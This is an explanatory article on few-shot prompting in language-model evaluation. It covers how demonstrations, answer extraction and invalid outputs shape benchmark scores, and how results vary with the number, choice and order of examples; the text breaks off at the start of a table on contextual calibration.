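# Few-Shot Examples and Invalid Outputs in Language-Model Evaluation

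## What a few-shot evaluation is and how its score is produced

A few-shot evaluation tests a language model by putting a small number of worked examples in the prompt, the text that the model receives, before the question to be scored. Each worked example is called a demonstration, or shot, and is usually a question with its answer. A k-shot evaluation has k demonstrations, so a zero-shot evaluation has none. Researchers run these tests on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report the share of questions the model gets right. Plotting that share against k, with all else held fixed, gives a shot curve.

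A shot curve can rise because the examples helped the model do the task, or because they showed it how to lay out its answers, so that the scoring program could find answers it had missed before. Telling these apart requires knowing how an evaluation gets from the prompt to the score.

### Next-token prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens x₀, …, xₙ₋₁, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written P(xₙ | x₀, …, xₙ₋₁). To generate text, a program picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random, with more probable tokens drawn more often.

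A base model is trained only to continue text. If it is given an exam question on its own, it may well write a second question, because exam papers usually list one question after another. An instruction-tuned model is trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations, so it will usually try to answer. A reasoning model is trained to write extended reasoning before its final answer. Reasoning written before the answer is called chain of thought (CoT), and a "no-CoT" evaluation requires the model to answer immediately.

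### Why the examples went into the prompt

Few-shot prompting became a standard way to test language models with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. Until then, the usual method was fine-tuning, which means training a model further on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples of a single task. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave three reasons to avoid fine-tuning. First, some tasks, such as critiquing a short story, have no large labelled dataset. Second, a large model can learn accidental patterns in a narrow dataset, so that its benchmark score exaggerates its ability. Third, people can do most language tasks after a brief instruction or a couple of examples, which suggests that a capable system should be able to as well.

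In the few-shot setting, Brown and colleagues put examples in GPT-3's prompt, as many as would fit in its context window of 2,048 tokens (typically 10 to 100), and did not update its weights. The model can use the examples only by processing them as text, and any gain disappears when they are removed from the prompt. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning, but left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one it saw in training.

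"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also notes that a zero-shot test can be unfair for reasons that have little to do with ability. Its example is a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash. A person could know every record and still not know which columns the table should have.

According to Lambert's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, the standard tests of base models used five demonstrations for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and eight for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. For models trained beyond the base stage, zero-shot prompting had become the norm by early 2025, and demonstrations are now very rare.

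### One prompt in two layouts

A k-shot prompt is a concatenation of strings. In the notation of Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, with ⊕ for joining one string to the next, it is

π(x, Dₖ) = I ⊕ T(x₁, y₁) ⊕ … ⊕ T(xₖ, yₖ) ⊕ Q(x)

Here, I is the instruction, T is a template that formats a demonstration question xᵢ with its answer yᵢ, Dₖ is the set of k demonstrations, and Q formats the scored question x. With k = 0, the prompt is just I ⊕ Q(x). Each added demonstration lengthens the prompt by roughly the same amount. The demonstrations must come from outside the scored set, or the prompt would contain answers to scored questions. Brown and colleagues usually drew a new random set of demonstrations from the task's training data for each scored question.

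For a base model, a two-shot prompt might look like this:

```
Answer each question with a number.

Question: Tom has 4 pens and buys 3 more. How many pens does Tom have?
Answer: 7

Question: A box holds 6 eggs. How many eggs do 5 boxes hold?
Answer: 30

Question: Mia reads 12 pages a day. How many pages does Mia read in 4 days?
Answer:
```

The text ends after the last "Answer:", where the pattern makes a number the likely continuation. The blank line between demonstrations and the single space before each answer match the default settings of lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source program for running such tests, as given in its *task configuration* documentation.

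A chat model takes a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for general instructions, "user" for the person and "assistant" for the model. The same material then goes into separate messages.

| Text | Place in the continuous layout | Place in the chat layout |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | First line | System message |
| The question about pens | After the first "Question:" | First user message |
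| 7 | After the first "Answer:" | First assistant message |
| The question about eggs | After the second "Question:" | Second user message |
| 30 | After the second "Answer:" | Second assistant message |
| The question about pages | After the third "Question:" | Third user message |
| The response to be scored | After the third "Answer:" | Third assistant message, which the model writes |

The evaluator wrote the assistant messages "7" and "30", although they are formatted as the model's own earlier turns. Before the model runs, a chat template joins all the messages into one sequence, with special tokens marking where each turn begins, so a chat model is also continuing a text. In lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat Templates*, alternating turns are the default once the evaluator turns the template on. The other option is to put the whole continuous text, including the demonstrations, into a single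 user message.

### From the response to a score

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark score as the output of a chain of functions that cover the data, the prompt, response generation, extraction with scoring, and aggregation. A change at any point in the chain can change the score even when the model stays the same. The question about Mia's pages, whose reference answer is 48, can illustrate the chain.

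The model receives the prompt and generates "48". It can then end the response itself by producing the end-of-sequence token (EOS), a special token that marks the end of its output. If the model produces EOS before any text, the response is empty.

A base model often keeps generating text after it answers the question. Because the prompt is a series of questions, a likely continuation is a blank line followed by another, invented question. The evaluator therefore chooses a stop sequence, a string that halts generation when the model produces it. The sample generative task in lm-evaluation-harness' *your first task* uses a blank line as its stop sequence.

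If neither EOS nor a stop sequence appears, generation stops at the evaluator's token limit, even if the response is incomplete. A reasoning model can reach that limit before it states an answer.

Companies that offer models over the internet usually report why a response ended. Anthropic's *stop reasons* lists separate values for a normal finish, a stop sequence, the token limit and a refusal. A response marked as a normal finish can still be empty, according to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*.

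The extractor, a rule or program, then picks the answer to be scored out of the response. This is simple when the response is "48". If the model instead wrote "Mia reads 12 × 4 = 48 pages," the result depends on the extractor. An extractor that takes the last number returns 48. One that takes the first number returns 12, so the model gets the question wrong. One that accepts only responses that consist of a bare number returns nothing. Dwivedi and Soni include this last outcome in their definition, where the extractor maps every possible output either to one of the allowed answers or to a special value, ⊥, for a parse failure.

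A response is invalid if no answer can be scored from it because it is empty, cut short or unparseable. Whether a response counts as invalid rather than wrong depends partly on the extractor, as Mia's pages show.

The scorer then compares the extracted answer with the reference. Under exact match, the simplest rule, an answer of 48 scores 1 and any other answer scores 0. If the evaluator ran the question several times, the program first reduces the results to one per question, for instance by majority vote. lm-evaluation-harness' *Concepts & Architecture* describes averaging over questions as the last step, and the mean of the ones and zeros is the accuracy.

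### Scoring without a response

All of this describes generative scoring. Multiple-choice questions allow a different method, log-probability scoring, in which the model generates nothing. Suppose the question about Mia came with the options 16, 36, 48 and 60. The program appends each option to the prompt in turn, runs the model, and reads off the probability that the model gave to each token of the option. For an option y with m tokens after a prompt x, it adds up the logarithms:

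log P(y | x) = log p(y₀ | x) + log p(y₁ | x, y₀) + … + log p(yₘ₋₁ | x, y₀, …, yₘ₋₂)

The program takes the option with the highest total log-probability as the model's answer. Log-probabilities are never positive, so extra tokens tend to lower the total, which gives short options an advantage. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual corrections. The program can divide the total by the option's length in tokens or bytes, or it can subtract the option's log-probability without the question, say after only the word "Answer:". Other tests print the options in the prompt with letters and compare only the probabilities of A, B, C and D, which makes the options' length irrelevant.

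Log-probability scoring always yields an answer because it selects the highest-scoring option, and the model writes no response that could be empty or cut short. This suits base models, which may rank the right option first but be unable to write a well-formatted answer. However, the method needs access to the model's probabilities, which Biderman and colleagues note that many commercial services withhold or limit. It also differs from how people use a chatbot. Lambert describes generation with answer extraction as the standard since about 2024 for models trained beyond the base stage.

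Generative scoring and log-probability scoring can give very different results for the same model. On RedSage-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, Berriche and colleagues found that Google's Gemma-4 scored 45.7% with generative scoring and 86.6% with log-probabilities, while Alibaba's Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% with generative scoring and 59.2% with log-probabilities. If a shot curve switched methods partway along, the scores before and after the switch would not be comparable.

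### The two factors in a generative score

Suppose an evaluator asks N questions, the extractor obtains an answer from n_valid of the responses, and n_correct of those answers match the reference. Three ratios follow:

- the valid-response rate, v = n_valid / N
- accuracy over valid responses, c = n_correct / n_valid
- accuracy over all questions, A = n_correct / N

An invalid response adds nothing to n_correct but still counts in N, so A treats it as wrong, whereas c leaves it out. Multiplying the first two ratios cancels n_valid:

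v × c = (n_valid / N) × (n_correct / n_valid) = n_correct / N = A

So A = v × c whenever there is at least one valid response. (With none, c is undefined and A is zero.) A demonstration can therefore raise A by raising v, c, or both. Here are two made-up outcomes for a model on 100 questions.

| Condition | Valid | Correct | v | c | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 80 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
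| Two-shot, first outcome | 100 | 60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Two-shot, second outcome | 80 | 60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Accuracy over all questions rises by 12 points in both outcomes. In the first, the entire gain comes from the model giving readable answers more often, since the share of readable answers that are right does not rise. In the second, readable answers are as common as before, but more of them are right. A reader can't tell these outcomes apart from the last column alone.

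Changes to a test other than added demonstrations can have the same effect. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of models made to compress their language, marks an answer wrong if the extractor misses it. On science and mathematics questions from MMLU, the valid-response rate of one small model, Gemma-4-E4B, rose from 49.2% to 87.9% when outputs became shorter. Part of any apparent gain in accuracy there comes from the extractor finding more answers, and the study does not report such gains where the starting valid-response rate was below 95%.

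Published papers use different names for these quantities. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) calls v the "output-validity rate" and A "strict Acc@1". The "response adherence rate" in *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025) is v for an extractor that accepts only responses beginning with a valid option. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) discards invalid outputs before computing its scores, as c does, and separately reports that 98.49% of outputs were valid.

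With so few invalid outputs, the two accuracies hardly differ. The gap between them, c − A = (1 − v) × c, cannot exceed the share of invalid responses, so here it is at most 1.51 percentage points. The gap is much larger on a task described by Berriche and colleagues, where Gemma-4 gave readable answers to only two of 1,000 questions. Both answers were correct, so c is 100% and A is 0.2%.

Reading c as ability with the formatting removed can mislead, because c averages over only the questions that got a readable answer, and that set changes when v changes. Dwivedi and Soni give a similar warning about their own valid-only score, since parse failures may be more common for some classes of question than for others. If two demonstrations made the 20 invalid responses in the table's zero-shot row readable, but only 6 of those 20 were correct and the other 80 answers stayed the same, A would rise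 from 0.48 to 0.54. But c would fall from 0.60 to 0.54, even though the model did no worse on any question.

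## Choosing how many demonstrations to use

The number of demonstrations that helps one model can hurt another, even on the same questions. Dwivedi and Soni gave five instruction-tuned models the same 200 news articles to sort into four topics, with 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 demonstrations in the prompt. They scored the models by macro-averaged F1. For each topic, F1 combines the share of the model's assignments to that topic that are correct and the share of the topic's articles that the model found. The macro average weights the four topics equally, and a perfect score is 1.

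| Model | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

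The curves for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini are close to flat. GPT-4o-mini gained 0.052 from eight demonstrations, but chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in eight (p = 0.12). Dwivedi and Soni estimate that confirming gains of 0.04 to 0.05 would take at least 700 articles, so 200 articles are too few to tell a flat curve from a gain of that size.

Llama 3.1 8B's performance jumps with one demonstration, holds steady up to five, and falls almost back to its starting level at eight. Dwivedi and Soni think the model could already classify the articles but needed an example of the answer format. They attribute the drop at eight to the longer prompt, which seems doubtful because eight news items fill only a small part of the model's 128,000-token context window.

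Llama 4 Scout scores highest with no demonstrations, and its score fluctuates as more are added. Dwivedi and Soni used one fixed set of demonstrations for each value of k, so the fluctuation may come from the particular examples. Llama 3.3 70B's score falls to 0.635 with two demonstrations and then partly recovers. Dwivedi and Soni suggest that this model explains its choice when given one or two examples and returns to short answers when given five or more. But they also cut off every response at 20 tokens, and their extractor took the first topic name it found. A response that began with an explanation could therefore lose credit for a topic mentioned in passing, which may account for some of the drop.

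Performance that improves with the first few demonstrations can level off or decline as more are added. In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) gave seven models up to 160 demonstrations of classifying software requirements by whether they describe what a program should do or how well it should do it. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B peaked at roughly 5 to 20 demonstrations and then slowly declined. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off and Mistral 7B kept improving. Llama 3.2 3B got worse from the start, and past 20 demonstrations it either put everything in one class or guessed. The examples most similar to each requirement were added first, so each further demonstration was less relevant, which may explain part of the decline.

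The number of demonstrations worth using depends on the task as well as the model. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotion, most models improved little beyond 16 to 32 demonstrations when choosing between two classes. With more classes, scores were still rising at 128 demonstrations, and the rise was nearly linear for the Llama and Mistral models.

### GPT-3's scores with zero, one and many examples

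OpenAI's 2020 results for GPT-3 supported using demonstrations but included an exception. The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Natural Questions (detailed factual questions) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| LAMBADA (the last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |

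GPT-3's few-shot score on Natural Questions was double its zero-shot score. OpenAI's researchers thought the questions might differ from most of the model's training text, which would make examples more helpful than on TriviaQA.

Compared with no examples, one example lowered the LAMBADA score by 3.7 points and a larger number raised it by 10.2. The test is difficult because many words could continue a passage, but only a word that ends it counts. To show the models this, the researchers wrote each demonstration as a sentence with a blank at the end, followed by the missing word. Every size of model they tried did worse with one such example than with none, perhaps because the models needed several to recognise the pattern. The zero-shot test didn't use blanks, so going from zero to one example also changed the layout. The effect of many examples depended on model size, and the smallest model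 lost almost 20 points.

The "few-shot" scores in the table use different values of k. Where a test had separate development questions, the researchers tried a few values on those and used the best one for the final score. More examples were usually better, but not always.

### Hundreds and thousands of demonstrations

GPT-3's short context window limited k. Later models have much longer windows, so researchers could test much larger values. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) did so on five classification datasets with between 6 and 151 possible labels, using a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had adapted to an 80,000-token context. Going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations raised the model's accuracy by an average of 36.8 points, and by 50.8 points on the dataset that gained most. On some datasets, accuracy was still rising past 2,000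 demonstrations.

Bertsch and colleagues restricted the model's output to valid labels, so the valid-response rate is 100% for every k. These gains therefore come entirely from higher accuracy on valid responses, not from better formatting.

Accuracy keeps rising as demonstrations are added partly because there are so many labels. With 151 labels, ten demonstrations leave at least 141 without an example. Bertsch and colleagues propose that the model mostly looks up the demonstrations that resemble the question, rather than working out a general rule from all of them. To test this, they restricted the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text. Each demonstration could draw only on nearby ones, while the question could still draw on all of them. Accuracy stayed nearly the same, but it should have fallen further if the model had needed to compare every demonstration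 with every other.

Accuracy hardly ever fell as Bertsch and colleagues added demonstrations, partly because they left out tasks on which more examples hurt even at small numbers, such as TacRED, where accuracy dropped between 1 and 10 demonstrations. Stronger models also had less to gain. On the dataset with 151 labels, the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B levelled off early in a sweep from 50 to 3,000 demonstrations. The models were free to write any label in this test, and the number of invalid labels kept falling after accuracy had stopped rising. Since A = v × c, a rising share of valid responses (v) with constant accuracy (A) means that accuracy among valid responses (c) was falling, as would happen if the responses that became valid were mostly wrong.

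*On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) compares different types of task using prompts of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. Classification performance improved steadily with more demonstrations, while the gains in summarisation shrank as the prompt grew.

The same number of demonstrations can also take up very different amounts of space in the prompt, so a number that works with one-line answers may be far too high with worked solutions. In the datasets that Bertsch and colleagues used, a customer query with its label takes about 22 tokens and a chat with its summary takes about 168, so 2,000 queries (around 45,000 tokens) fill almost the same space as 250 chats. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports a case where length seems to have been the main problem. Replacing random demonstrations with longer ones, retrieved from problems that were hard for the model,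 cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. Accuracy went back to about 68.1% when the researchers used fewer of the long examples, so that the total length matched the original prompt.

### From five-shot to zero-shot testing

Conventions such as five-shot MMLU come from the testing of base models, which need a pattern that they can continue. According to Lambert, evaluators gave them three to eight examples, and sometimes more. The counts had to stay low because early models could read only a little text at once. Demonstrations with intermediate steps also got base models to write out their reasoning, and scores on math and reasoning tests jumped. Once a laboratory had published a score with a given number of examples, others had a reason to use the same number so that their scores could be compared.

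In practice, the number of demonstrations varied. Somani (2024), in an unfinished draft, lists the numbers that developers reported for well-known tests: five for MMLU, eight for the multilingual math test MGSM, three for the reading test DROP, four for the competition math test MATH, and none for the programming test HumanEval. The draft lists 11 for GSM8K, although base models were usually given eight.

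Instruction tuning removed the main reason for demonstrations, because an evaluator could now describe the answer format in words. Lambert's example is the MMLU prompt for Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, which instructs the model to reason concisely and end with "Therefore, the answer is" and a letter in brackets. The Tülu 3 evaluations still mixed zero-shot and few-shot prompts in the summer of 2024, only months before zero-shot became the norm. Somani's draft recommends reporting large models zero-shot, or with two demonstrations at most, and using more for smaller models, which still benefited from them.

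Instruction tuning does not seem to consistently make a model worse at using demonstrations, even though it encourages long, chatty answers. *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free* (İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of 18 models on 21 few-shot tasks. The base version scored higher for nine models and the instruction-tuned version for the other nine. The largest gap was for Llama 2 70B, whose base version led by 64.8 to 60.9. Among the Llama models, the base version led in generations 2 and 3, and the instruction-tuned version led from 3.1 onwards.

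İrsoy and colleagues also built models that lie between the two versions. If W_B stands for the base model's weights and W_I for the instruction-tuned model's, the weights of the mixture are

W_B + λ(W_I − W_B)

where λ = 0 gives the base model and λ = 1 the instruction-tuned one. For all 18 models the best few-shot score came at a λ below 1, often between 0.5 and 0.6, and for 17 of them the mixture beat both originals. The gains were at most 2.5 points, and the mixtures did worse at answering open-ended requests. So full instruction tuning does seem to cost something on few-shot tasks, though not much. The number of demonstrations stayed the same within each task, so the comparison doesn't tell an evaluator which k suits either version.

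### Why reasoning models can lose accuracy

The best-known advice against demonstrations comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which reports that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the reasoning model's performance and recommends describing the problem and the output format instead. The paper gives no scores to show the size of the effect, and its results table includes one three-shot test, DROP. OpenAI made a milder claim about its first reasoning model, o1. According to *A Preliminary Study of o1 in Medicine* (2024), the company suggested that examples might not help because o1 already reasons by itself. Consistent with this, *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) found that an early version of o1 beat GPT-4 on medical tests even when GPT-4 used Medprompt, an elaborate method that includes carefully chosen examples. This shows that o1 could do without the method, but not that examples would have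 hurt it.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, measured the harm directly. One possible explanation was that the usual demonstrations, written for weaker models, were too crude for reasoning models. Cheng and colleagues (2025) had also suggested that for strong models such examples may only enforce the output format. Wang and colleagues therefore used long, high-quality solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and retrieved the solved problems most similar to each question. They tested five models from the Qwen3 family and a family trained on R1's outputs.

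All five models did worse with demonstrations, and worse still as the number grew. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, one demonstration lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 points and three by 4 to 8. The models trained on R1's outputs also lost accuracy, although the demonstrations were in the style they had learned from.

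Wang and colleagues trace the losses to two kinds of mistake. In the first, the model treats a similar problem as the same problem. One demonstration asked for two four-digit numbers, made from the digits 1 to 8, that were as close together as possible, and its solution split the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The scored question also used the digits 1 to 8, but asked about divisibility by 22. The model reused the requirement that both groups add up to 18. That requirement also holds for the new question, but Wang and colleagues count its reuse as a mistake because the model did not apply the conditions for divisibility by 22, such as an even last digit.

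In the second kind of mistake, the model fails to carry over a method that would have worked. A demonstration rewrote a rule about neighbours as a list of forbidden pairs. The scored question was about choosing chairs so that no chosen chair has chosen chairs on both sides, which forbids three in a row but allows two. Listing the seats the same way would have made this clear. The model skipped the list and wrongly ruled out any two adjacent chairs.

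To check whether copying was the cause, Wang and colleagues let the model reason with the demonstration in view, then removed it before the model wrote its answer. This did better than an ordinary one-shot prompt but worse than no demonstration at all, so much of the harm must occur during the reasoning. A more elaborate procedure beat zero-shot prompting. The model first compares the demonstration problem with the new one, then writes down which methods carry over, and finally solves the new problem without seeing the old solution. With this procedure, GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, went from 34% to 48% on AIME. The demonstrations therefore contained useful information, but the models couldn't use it well when it was simply placed in the prompt.

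*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025), by contrast, reports that CoT prompting, with or without examples, helps reasoning models in most cases, and that one demonstration gives the best results. The prompts may help partly by reducing overthinking. Without them, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reconsidered its work more than 800 times per question on average on difficult datasets. The two studies used different demonstrations, and the very long solutions in Wang and colleagues' tests may be unusually distracting. Neither study supports giving a reasoning model several worked solutions.

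Tests from 2026 mostly show the same pattern. *Absurd World* (2026) uses reasoning problems in which the ordinary rules of the world have changed, and few-shot prompts lowered the scores of nearly all models. An updated version of DeepSeek-R1 solved every problem zero-shot and between 88% and 98% with demonstrations, depending on the rules. Because its zero-shot score was already perfect, this case can't show whether examples might also have helped. Scores also fell for non-reasoning models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, which dropped from 89% to 67% on one set of rules.

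*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) tested how well OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could control robots. With no demonstration, the model succeeded in 22.9% of 340 test cases. One demonstration, given either as images or as text, didn't raise that rate. In the 150 cases from tasks where it had never succeeded without a demonstration, it succeeded twice with images and never with text. It also lost some successes on tasks it could already do. The experiment can't separate the effect of the demonstration's content from the effects of its format, the longer prompt or chance.

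### When the model must answer at once

Demonstrations may matter more in a no-CoT test, where the model can't work out from a written instruction what the task requires. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) measures how far a description can replace demonstrations. Each task has a hidden average, and the demonstrations are numbers scattered around it with a standard deviation of 60. The model predicts the next number, and its error is the distance between its prediction and the hidden average.

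With nothing else to go on, the best prediction is roughly the average of the n numbers shown, and its typical error is

60 / √n

This comes to 60 with one demonstration, 30 with four, 15 with 16 and 7.5 with 64. Halving the error takes four times as many demonstrations, so even a perfect predictor's curve gets steadily flatter. Nguyen and colleagues tested language models with 1 to 64 demonstrations. They started at one because the models rarely answered with a number when the prompt had neither an example nor a description. The error of one small model, Qwen3.5 9B, stopped falling after about 32 demonstrations.

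The researchers then added a sentence that gave the hidden average to within a standard deviation of 10. For an ideal predictor, that sentence is as informative as 60² / 10² = 36 demonstrations. GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B gained about that much from it when they could reason first. With reasoning turned off, none of the five models tested that way gained even a third as much. This suggests that an evaluator who turns reasoning off can't count on a description to replace examples. The evidence is limited to number estimation, though, and few real instructions are so exact.

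Reasoning can also make models worse at using demonstrations. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on nine datasets in which the model must find a rule from examples and apply it to a new case. The demonstrations were the same whether or not the model reasoned, and contained only inputs and outputs. Models scored 5.1 points higher on average when they answered directly than when they used CoT. On the two datasets where Zheng and colleagues could vary the number of demonstrations, from 3 to 15, this gap grew as the number increased.

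This is partly because written reasoning separates the demonstrations from the answer. When Zheng and colleagues had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering, accuracy generally fell as this filler got longer. Moving the model's own reasoning before the demonstrations improved accuracy, but not to the level of direct answers. The models were also poor at stating the rule. On one dataset, they found the rule and applied it correctly in only 5.32% of cases, yet CoT gave the right answer in 16.65%, so many right answers came with a wrong explanation.

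Unlike in these tasks, the examples in MMLU or GSM8K usually contain nothing the model needs to answer the next question. But results on these tasks show that the gap between CoT and no-CoT scores can depend on k, so a comparison at one k may not hold at another.

This problem arises in the largest no-CoT study so far, *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. To measure how much a model can work out without written reasoning that people could check, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering math, coding, knowledge, tool use and safety-related questions. They estimated each model's time horizon, the time a person typically needs for tasks the model gets right half the time. GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes. The horizon doubled every 373 days (95% confidence interval 167 to 691 days).

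To stop the models from reasoning first, Ward and colleagues wrote separate prompts for each benchmark and restricted the form of the output. Demonstrations helped show the models this format. In their summary of the study, the researchers don't say how many demonstrations they used or give results for different numbers, so it is unclear from the summary how much the horizons depend on the number of demonstrations.

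The choice of k could affect the trend in either direction. If older base models had too few examples to pick up the format, their estimated horizons would be too short, and later progress would look faster than it was. Ward and colleagues note that forced short answers may be unfamiliar to reasoning models and lower their results, which would make progress look slower. They computed their confidence interval by resampling the benchmarks, questions and runs 10,000 times, with an allowance for errors in the human times, but it doesn't cover the effect of choosing a different k.

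### Picking k

The evidence supports different starting points for different tests.

| Model and purpose | Starting k | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Base model that writes its answers | 3 to 8 | It needs a pattern to continue |
| Instruction-tuned model, to measure ordinary use | 0, with the answer format described | People rarely include examples, and examples can lower the score |
| Instruction-tuned model that ignores the described format | 1 or 2 | One example can be enough to fix the format |
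| Reasoning model | 0, with 1 as a check | Several worked solutions tend to distract it |
| Sorting into dozens of categories, to find the best attainable score | 32, then doubling until the curve levels off | Each category needs examples |
| Any model under no-CoT conditions | Several small values for each model | Descriptions alone work less well without reasoning |

Comparing models is harder because any single k may suit some of them better than others. In Dwivedi and Soni's results, Llama 3.3 70B is the best of the five models with no demonstrations and Llama 3.1 8B is the worst. With two demonstrations, the 70B model is the worst and the 8B model is third. Both rankings use the same k for every model, so either would look fair if published alone.

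Evaluators can also give each model the k that suits it best, which comes closer to measuring what each can do. They then have to choose k on separate questions, as OpenAI did for GPT-3 where it could, because picking the highest score on the test itself favours lucky results. Dwivedi and Soni's scores have a standard error of roughly 0.02. If a model were equally good at all six values of k and the errors were independent, its highest score would be about 1.27 standard errors too high on average, or 0.025. Using the same articles for every k makes the errors more alike and the bias smaller, but Gemini's best score was only 0.036 above its zero-shot score.

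Evaluators can avoid choosing a single k by publishing scores for a range of values. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, has a design that others could copy. It uses 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 demonstrations with the same instruction. For every k above zero, the researchers drew ten sets of demonstrations, and they report the average score and how much it varied between sets. This takes at least 61 runs through the test questions for each model. An evaluator who can't do that many runs can still test every model both zero-shot and at the customary k, which is enough to catch a reversal like the one between the two Llama models.

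## Separating the number of examples from their choice, order and layout

Running a test once at each k can't isolate the effect of k, because other things change with it. Going from four demonstrations to five adds a particular example, may put a different example next to the scored question, shifts the balance of answers and lengthens the prompt. With two possible answers, any odd k gives one answer more demonstrations than the other. These side effects can change the score more than the increase in k does.

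### Which examples appear

Some demonstrations reveal more about the task than others. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) describes a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, then asks about the USA. The task could be to name either the capital or the largest city. Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul would show that it is the largest city, since neither Sydney nor Istanbul is a capital.

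Tong and colleagues tested the effect of example choice by asking models for the sport associated with a country. Qwen-30B-A3B scored 16.4% with eight examples that fitted several rules and 55.9% with eight that pointed to one rule. The gap generally widened as the number of examples rose from two to eight, so the choice of examples affected how scores changed as examples were added, as well as the scores themselves.

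It can also change the curve's shape. *Large Language Models are Demonstration Pre-Selectors for Themselves* (2025) reports these accuracies for Gemma-2 2B, a small model that had to sort sentences into subjective and objective:

| Selection rule | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.0 | 62.3 | 68.0 | 50.3 |
| Similarity | 48.1 | 82.5 | 91.5 | 86.2 |
| Diversity | 48.1 | 74.2 | 84.2 | 85.6 |

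Going from five to ten examples seems to seriously reduce accuracy when the examples are random, but accuracy still rises slightly when they are diverse. One unlucky order can't explain the difference, because the results are averages over eight random seeds and five orders.

Scores also vary between random draws of examples. *TraceLLM* (2026), a study of tracing software requirements, used five random sets of examples and ran each five times. Scores varied by 0.03 to 0.08, as much as many of the gains that people attribute to using more examples.

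### The balance and order of answers

The best-known evidence on order comes from the first GPT-3 models. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version four film reviews labelled positive or negative, then asked it to label others. Changing only the order of the four reviews could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. With one pair of reviews, the model scored 88.5% when the negative review came first and 51.3% when it came second.

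Zhao and colleagues traced much of this to two biases. Majority-label bias is a tendency to give the answer most common among the demonstrations. Recency bias is a tendency to repeat answers from near the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh majority-label bias. When three positive reviews came before one negative review, the model labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative.

Majority-label bias also explains why some early shot curves dip at k = 1, where there is only one answer to copy. On DBPedia, a test with 14 topics, the same model's accuracy fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one, because it often repeated the topic of that example.

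Zhao and colleagues proposed contextual calibration to correct for such biases. The evaluator keeps the demonstrations but replaces the scored question with text that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would then give "positive" and "negative" equal probabilities, but with one prompt GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%. For each real question, the evaluator divides each answer's probability by its probability for "N/A" and picks the answer with the highest ratio. Suppose a review gets 58% for "positive" and 42% for "negative". The ratios are 0.58 / 0.618 ≈ 0.94 and 0.42 / 0.382 ≈ 1.10, so the corrected answer is "negative".

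The correction changed the shot curves considerably. These accuracies are averages over five random sets of demonstrations:

| Task and model | Method | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
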